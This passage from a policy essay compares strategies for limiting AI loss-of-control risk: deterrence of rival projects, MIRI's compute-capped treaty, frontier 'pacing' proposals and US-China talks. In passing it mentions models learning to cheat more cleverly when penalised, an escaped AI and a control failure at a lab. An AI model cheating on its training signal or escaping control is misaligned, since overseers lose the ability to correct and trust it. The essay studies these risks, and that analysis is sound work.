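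Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a finish line, such as an advantage big enough to dominate everyone else, and remark that "there is no GDP race". A country that falls behind in drones or factory output can catch up later, so it has less reason to gamble on an intelligence recursion. If the choice really were between competing for economic and military strength and sprinting to superintelligence, someone worried about loss of control should prefer the first.

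But it would be hard to keep the two apart, because both use the same chips and scientists. The companies that sell AI tools to offices and armies also train the most advanced models, so wider adoption helps pay for frontier research. Factories also make a superintelligence more valuable to whoever builds it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if a superintelligence designed a perfect missile defence, how fast it could be built might depend on existing industrial capacity. The earlier payoff example showed that a builder with a better chance of a monopoly will accept a higher risk of losing control.

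Competition in adopting AI is the safer kind, but it also erodes human control, and this can happen without a race toward a fixed goal. A country that avoided a recursion but competed hard in adoption would replace a sudden danger with a gradual one. This is probably a good trade, but only if people use the extra time a gradual process allows to notice mistakes.

### American policy since July 2025

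The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's first section, as reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with the demand that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and also lead in applying them. It presents economic and military competition as a single goal.

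Much of that section is about adoption. The administration sees slow adoption in large organisations as the main bottleneck and wants a "try-first" culture across industry. It plans regular comparisons of how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI, and would limit federal AI funding for states whose regulations might make the funding less effective. Other parts would reduce the risk of losing control, including a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and intelligence gathering on foreign frontier projects. A deterrence regime would also need that intelligence. The plan offers displaced workers mainly retraining, which Hendrycks and colleagues think may prove inadequate if AI improves faster than people can learn new jobs.

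The Genesis Mission, launched that November, is closer to the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, even though the executive order compares it with the Manhattan Project. AIP, a publisher of science policy news, reports that the mission focuses on energy, scientific discovery and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors among its priority fields, and automating research workflows among its aims. Using AI to design better materials is very different from using it to design its own successors, but automated chip research comes closer because it would speed up AI itself.

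Military policy is a better test, because Hendrycks and colleagues ask for care there. On 12 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy that describes AI adoption as "a race", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The memo requires monthly demonstrations of progress on its leading projects and gives every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three projects to follow them (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

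If Hegseth used "alignment" in its usual AI sense, meaning that a system does what its makers intend, he accepted a higher risk of losing control in order to stay ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this reasoning in a race to superintelligence, but here it concerns ordinary adoption. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon's strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. An officer under orders to show progress every month has a stronger reason to deploy a system than to delay it, though deadlines need not lead to careless work, and a programme to test AI could have them too.

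Trump does not distinguish between the two competitions in his statements. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece, when a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and he dismissed the idea of guardrails. Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. The piece is hostile, but the remarks fit the opening of the Action Plan.

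None of these programmes is a state project to build a superintelligence, so in practice the government has mostly competed over adoption and industry. But its stated goal is to lead in everything, and it leaves frontier development to private companies that it wants to regulate lightly. A rival government that read the Action Plan would have little reason to think the United States had given up on a monopoly, and the defence of the pillar depends on rivals being able to tell whether it has.

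### Whether the pillar follows from loss of control

Some of the pillar's measures follow from the risk of losing control, and the rest follow from rivalry between states. If that rivalry ended but AI remained as hard to control as it is now, governments would have little reason to subsidise chip factories, and even less to build armed drones or AI hacking tools. They would still want to require identifiers for AI agents, ban AI lies and refuse to grant AIs rights. They would also have as much reason as before to give citizens some power over the machines that replaced them.

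Rivalry between states will not end soon, so even someone who ranks loss of control as the top risk has an indirect reason to want a strong state. A government that fears defeat may gamble on a dangerous AI project that a secure one would refuse. This justifies enough strength to feel safe, such as a chip supply that would survive a war, but not a lead over the rival, because that makes the rival insecure and more likely to gamble.

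Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how much strength is enough. They measure economic strength partly by AI's share of GDP, which a competitive state would try to raise. Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to track this share, but as a sign of how much influence people are losing. A government that put control first would have to decide in advance the share at which it would slow adoption, and persuade its rivals to accept a similar limit.

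## The strategies of those who rank loss of control first

People who rank loss of control first mostly want states to agree to limit AI development itself and to apply that limit to their own companies. Hendrycks and colleagues considered one version in 2025 and rejected it. Later proposals differ mainly in how they deal with the reasons for that rejection.

### The objections to a moratorium

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt to AI development, whether immediate or triggered when tests show that a model has a hazardous ability such as hacking or acting on its own. Militaries want exactly these abilities, so a test result meant to trigger a pause would make the system more attractive to them. A treaty would not help if nobody could check compliance, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Without the threat of force, states would also break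 the treaty, and some would start an intelligence recursion.

The events of 2026 fit the point about militaries fairly well. No great power paused when OpenAI's Astra reached the top cyber level in September. Companies have been somewhat more willing to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But pausing after an accident is easier than giving up an ability an army wants.

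The point about verification is weaker than it looks. To support it, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on methods for verifying international AI agreements. A few pages later they recommend verification as a way to make a standoff safer, citing a report on the same subject by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. So they think verification is possible, and they expect states to accept it after a standoff has begun because inspections would make sabotage less likely.

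The objection that a moratorium would lack force applies only to a treaty without enforcement. The paper's table of low, medium and high control shows how much enforcement matters. It lists "Pause AI" as high control, but its historical weapons examples include the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as medium control, even though that organisation's inspectors police an outright ban on a whole class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is listed as low control. By that standard, a moratorium with inspectors could count as medium control, the level that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends throughout. The comparison is limited, though, because the chemical weapons ban left most of the chemical industry alone, while a halt to frontier training would stop the AI industry's main work.

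### MIRI's draft agreement

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the argument into separate claims and finds that a decision to stop also depends on two that the book defends much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now.

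Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) supply much of that missing argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, without relying on the book's certainty. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They add that a halt would also hold back destabilising weapons, mass unemployment and misuse, so a government could support it without believing in AI takeover.

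The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would ban new training runs of that size. People could keep using existing AI.

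Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would need. They would also restrict some research, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. They would monitor that research through interviews and whistleblowers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

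To answer the objection about secret work, the coalition would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and nearly two years to reach the upper one. Small illegal clusters are therefore a minor problem. But a state that hid 100,000 chips could reach the upper limit in under three hours and exceed it about 260 times over in a month. The scheme depends mostly on finding large hoards, and it is most likely to succeed there because large datacentres use a lot of power. The research limits would be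 much harder to police, because a new algorithm can begin as one person's idea and everyone who knows about it may want to keep it secret.

For enforcement, Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of a superintelligence project. They want the rules to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. A draft treaty article reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would also commit each member to assist, or at least not impede, other members' "reasonable measures" against development in states outside the treaty.

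These penalties could probably restrain a small state. Between the United States and China, sanctions would hurt both sides, and neither could outvote the other on a council of two. If one cheated on a large scale, the other's last resort would be to threaten the cheater's datacentres. MIRI's plan therefore meets the objection about force with much the same threat that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and it is open to the same doubt about whether anyone would carry out that threat.

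The plan has no comparable answer to the military objection. Armed forces could keep the AI they already have, and a state that fears its rival's future systems more than it wants its own would have a reason to sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

### Two reasons to threaten a datacentre

David Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, had already compared MAIM with Yudkowsky's 2023 call to enforce a moratorium by force. Hendrycks and colleagues do without the moratorium, since under MAIM each state makes threats on its own behalf. Abecassis treats both as ways to deter states from dangerous AI by putting their projects at risk.

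Yudkowsky's attack would punish a state for breaking a moratorium that the attacker also obeys. Under MAIM, a state may attack because it judges that a rival is bidding for dominance, and may then keep building its own AI. A target that gives in may therefore leave the attacker ahead, so it has more reason to hold out, hide or strike back than a state under a moratorium, which would lose only what everyone else has already given up.

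Hendrycks and colleagues say they describe a dynamic between great powers and do not advocate attacks. They distinguish their position from proposals for a "pivotal act", in which someone, not necessarily a government, would use advanced AI to do something like melting the world's AI chips. They cite a published discussion of the idea between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The distinction is fair, because a pivotal act would itself require powerful AI that nobody knows how to control. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal is much closer to theirs, since it relies on states and their existing weapons.

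MIRI's agreement would keep the chip tracking from the nonproliferation pillar and, as a last resort, the threat against datacentres. It would drop most of the competition to build more capable models. It would also limit the coalition's own laboratories, which the nonproliferation pillar does not do.

### Slowing down without stopping

AI companies' own staff asked for less in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of them published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. OpenAI and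 Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Automated AI research is also the main thing Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to deter. Unlike them, the signatories want a brake that would work on their own employers, and they are asking for it before anyone has decided to use it. Their request is modest and leaves open who would apply the brake, but it partly meets the objection about verification, since a government that builds the tools early will have them when a treaty becomes possible.

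Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer.

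In the first of his three steps, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check safety practices during and after training. Anthropic immediately committed to this. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as it can be verified. He says that pacing does not mean halting training.

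In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is close to the red line in MAIM, except that a government would enforce it on its own companies by law. Someone who ranks loss of control first should count this as an improvement, because a law would cover a friendly laboratory that nobody would sabotage, and it wouldn't depend on a foreign spy detecting recursive self-improvement.

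The evaluators are the part of the plan that others can already judge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment, which OpenAI matched, but says the laboratories have not let evaluators see everything an employee can, to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to open their systems to evaluators they chose themselves, they will probably resist Chinese inspectors much harder. This hesitation is the best recent evidence that verification is a serious obstacle.

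Amodei keeps more of the competitiveness pillar than MIRI does. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He would end sales of AI chips to China and penalise the unauthorised training of models on American models' output. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft.

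In his plan, America's lead keeps a rival from exploiting its restraint, as the threat of sabotage does in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect trouble from this, because they think superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If the lead were wide enough for America to slow down safely, China might respond with sabotage. The danger would be smaller if America could convince China that it was using the lead to be careful. Embedded evaluators might help if Chinese officials trusted their reports.

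Paul Christiano, who thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, spent the last of his Hinton Lectures on what to do about it. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the published version, says the lecture covers transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what slowing down would involve. In his summary, Christiano leans towards slowing down immediately, until laboratories and governments are secure and well organised enough to stop quickly in an emergency. Christiano's reason is that current fixes for misbehaviour are partial. For example, developers who penalise a model for cheating sometimes teach it to cheat more cleverly.

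Suppose a reliable way to halt AI development takes 18 months to build, and AI would reach a dangerous level in 12 months at the present pace. At half that pace, AI would take 24 months to reach that level, and the means of halting it would be ready six months earlier. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger before slowing down would have no reliable way to halt. This argument is a good answer to people who accept that a halt may be needed someday but see no reason to act yet. It doesn't resolve which country slows first.

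### The supervised recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues want any standoff to end eventually. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, and they expect states that want the benefits of AI to accept them. Joint off-switches could follow. Once growing wealth has eased relations between the powers, a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could proceed towards superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk.

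The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* is closer to MIRI's agreement than the dispute over moratoriums suggests. Both plans postpone superintelligence but eventually allow it, and both rely on inspections. If states also kept to Compton's limit, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, the result would amount to a moratorium on recursion that lasts until states meet a safety condition.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether threats or verification should come first. Hendrycks and colleagues would start with threats and let them lead to verification, while Scher and colleagues want an agreement and verification first, in stages, with threats held in reserve. Which order is better depends on whether verification gets easier or harder with time. Scher and colleagues think it gets harder, because chips will spread, supply chains will become less concentrated, and AI may start to speed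 up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for AI inspectors that could confirm a datacentre was obeying the rules without revealing its secrets, which might help once AI development is less centralised. But they call this idea speculative, and governments could start tracing chips with methods they already have, so waiting seems worse.

The plans also differ on what happens before the end point. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress", so companies could keep making models more capable until just short of a recursion. That would be acceptable if the main danger were a sudden monopoly, but much less so if control can fail without a recursion, as it did at OpenAI in July. Scher and colleagues would stop training far earlier, and they think the halt might have to last decades.

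The strategies also differ on what would end the wait, which is probably the most important difference for someone who ranks loss of control first. Scher and colleagues would resume once researchers had solved the critical problems of making an AI's aims match ours. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise economic growth and better relations between the powers, which could arrive long before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence. The United States and China might then start a joint recursion, and neither would threaten to sabotage it because both would be taking part. The only protection left would be the low risk tolerance, and the powers would be judging their own project.

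The public campaign for a ban sets a stricter test than either government is likely to choose. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed. Hendrycks and colleagues would give up little by adding a similar scientific condition to the supervised recursion, and doing so would remove most of their disagreement with MIRI about the goal.

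### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any plan that covers China depends on whether the US and Chinese governments can agree on anything. The first reactions to Amodei's September essay were poor. President Trump refused to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That response was predictable, because the plan invites China to cooperate while ending chip sales to it.

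Thirteen days after the essay, following Xi Jinping's state visit, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. According to Reuters, the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the reporting channel and the encouragement of further cooperation.

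The talks show that the two governments will discuss advanced AI as a shared problem, which many people had doubted. They are weak evidence that the governments would accept limits, because a hotline needs no inspectors and neither side has to give up computing power for it. That same November, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese companies' access to American chips, so the talks did not interrupt the competition.

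The Cold War suggests how long the next steps can take. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A partial ban on nuclear tests followed within two months, but the first limits on their strategic missiles came only in 1972. The test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. A cap on the largest training runs might be a similar first step, because the datacentres are hard to hide. But if Christiano is right about the next three years, a nine-year wait for real limits would be far too long.

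The channel may be more useful for an accident than for a treaty. A government that learned of an escaped AI could warn the other before the AI spread and explain that the resulting cyberattacks were not deliberate. But it could report only what its companies had noticed and told it, and in July OpenAI's staff took eight days to start investigating.

### Whether a pause is more dangerous than rivalry

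Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The fear that China will build superintelligence first is a strong argument against an American pause that China doesn't join. A country that slows down alone can gain at most as much time as its initial lead. If America had a six-month lead, roughly what Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025, and worked at half speed, China would catch up after a year and America would have gained six months. Amodei's year or two would need a longer lead. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that tightening chip controls and stopping model copying might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would also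 help talks with Chinese experts about safety.

thezvi believes the American lead is already larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further and not just catch up. Catching up is easier, since the follower can copy what has worked. He also says there are other ways to restrain China. If he is right, America could slow down for longer than its apparent lead suggests, because a rival that reached the frontier might not get far beyond it.

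None of this is an argument against a pause that includes China. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined. Amodei's other reasons suggest he would not, and those reasons need a separate answer.

The benefits lost by delaying AI can be large enough to affect whether a delay is worthwhile. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If each year of delay led to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented, then, counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point (20 million divided by 8 billion). A twenty-year halt would lead to 400 million deaths and would have to cut the chance by more than 5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could accept that halt, but someone who puts it at 1 percent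 should reject it even if it removed the risk completely. Someone who also counts future generations would accept it for a much smaller reduction.

Amodei's claim that AI can be built safely is harder to assess because he gives little evidence for it. thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes it nor how Anthropic would notice if it were false. Amodei's view that current models are a "gold mine" for research also weakens the case against a temporary halt, because if he is right, researchers could use the halt to learn from those models.

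Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also concede that it could make authoritarian rule easier, although they think the present course is worse in that respect. One could add the danger that the halt fails. If factories kept making chips during the halt and the agreement then collapsed, developers would have far more computing power than when they stopped, and each would fear that the others had a head start. The race could then be faster than it was before the halt.

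That danger is a reason to limit chip production as well as training, and to agree in advance on how a halt would end. It also makes a long halt more fragile than a short one. Amodei's preferred alternative, a coalition of democracies that stays ahead, also has a weakness. The Toda Peace Institute points out that a catastrophic loss of control would affect members of such a coalition and everyone else alike, and that verification must cover the places where the risks are, including countries that nobody trusts. A careful coalition would still be exposed to a careless rival outside it, and its lead would give that rival a reason to hurry.
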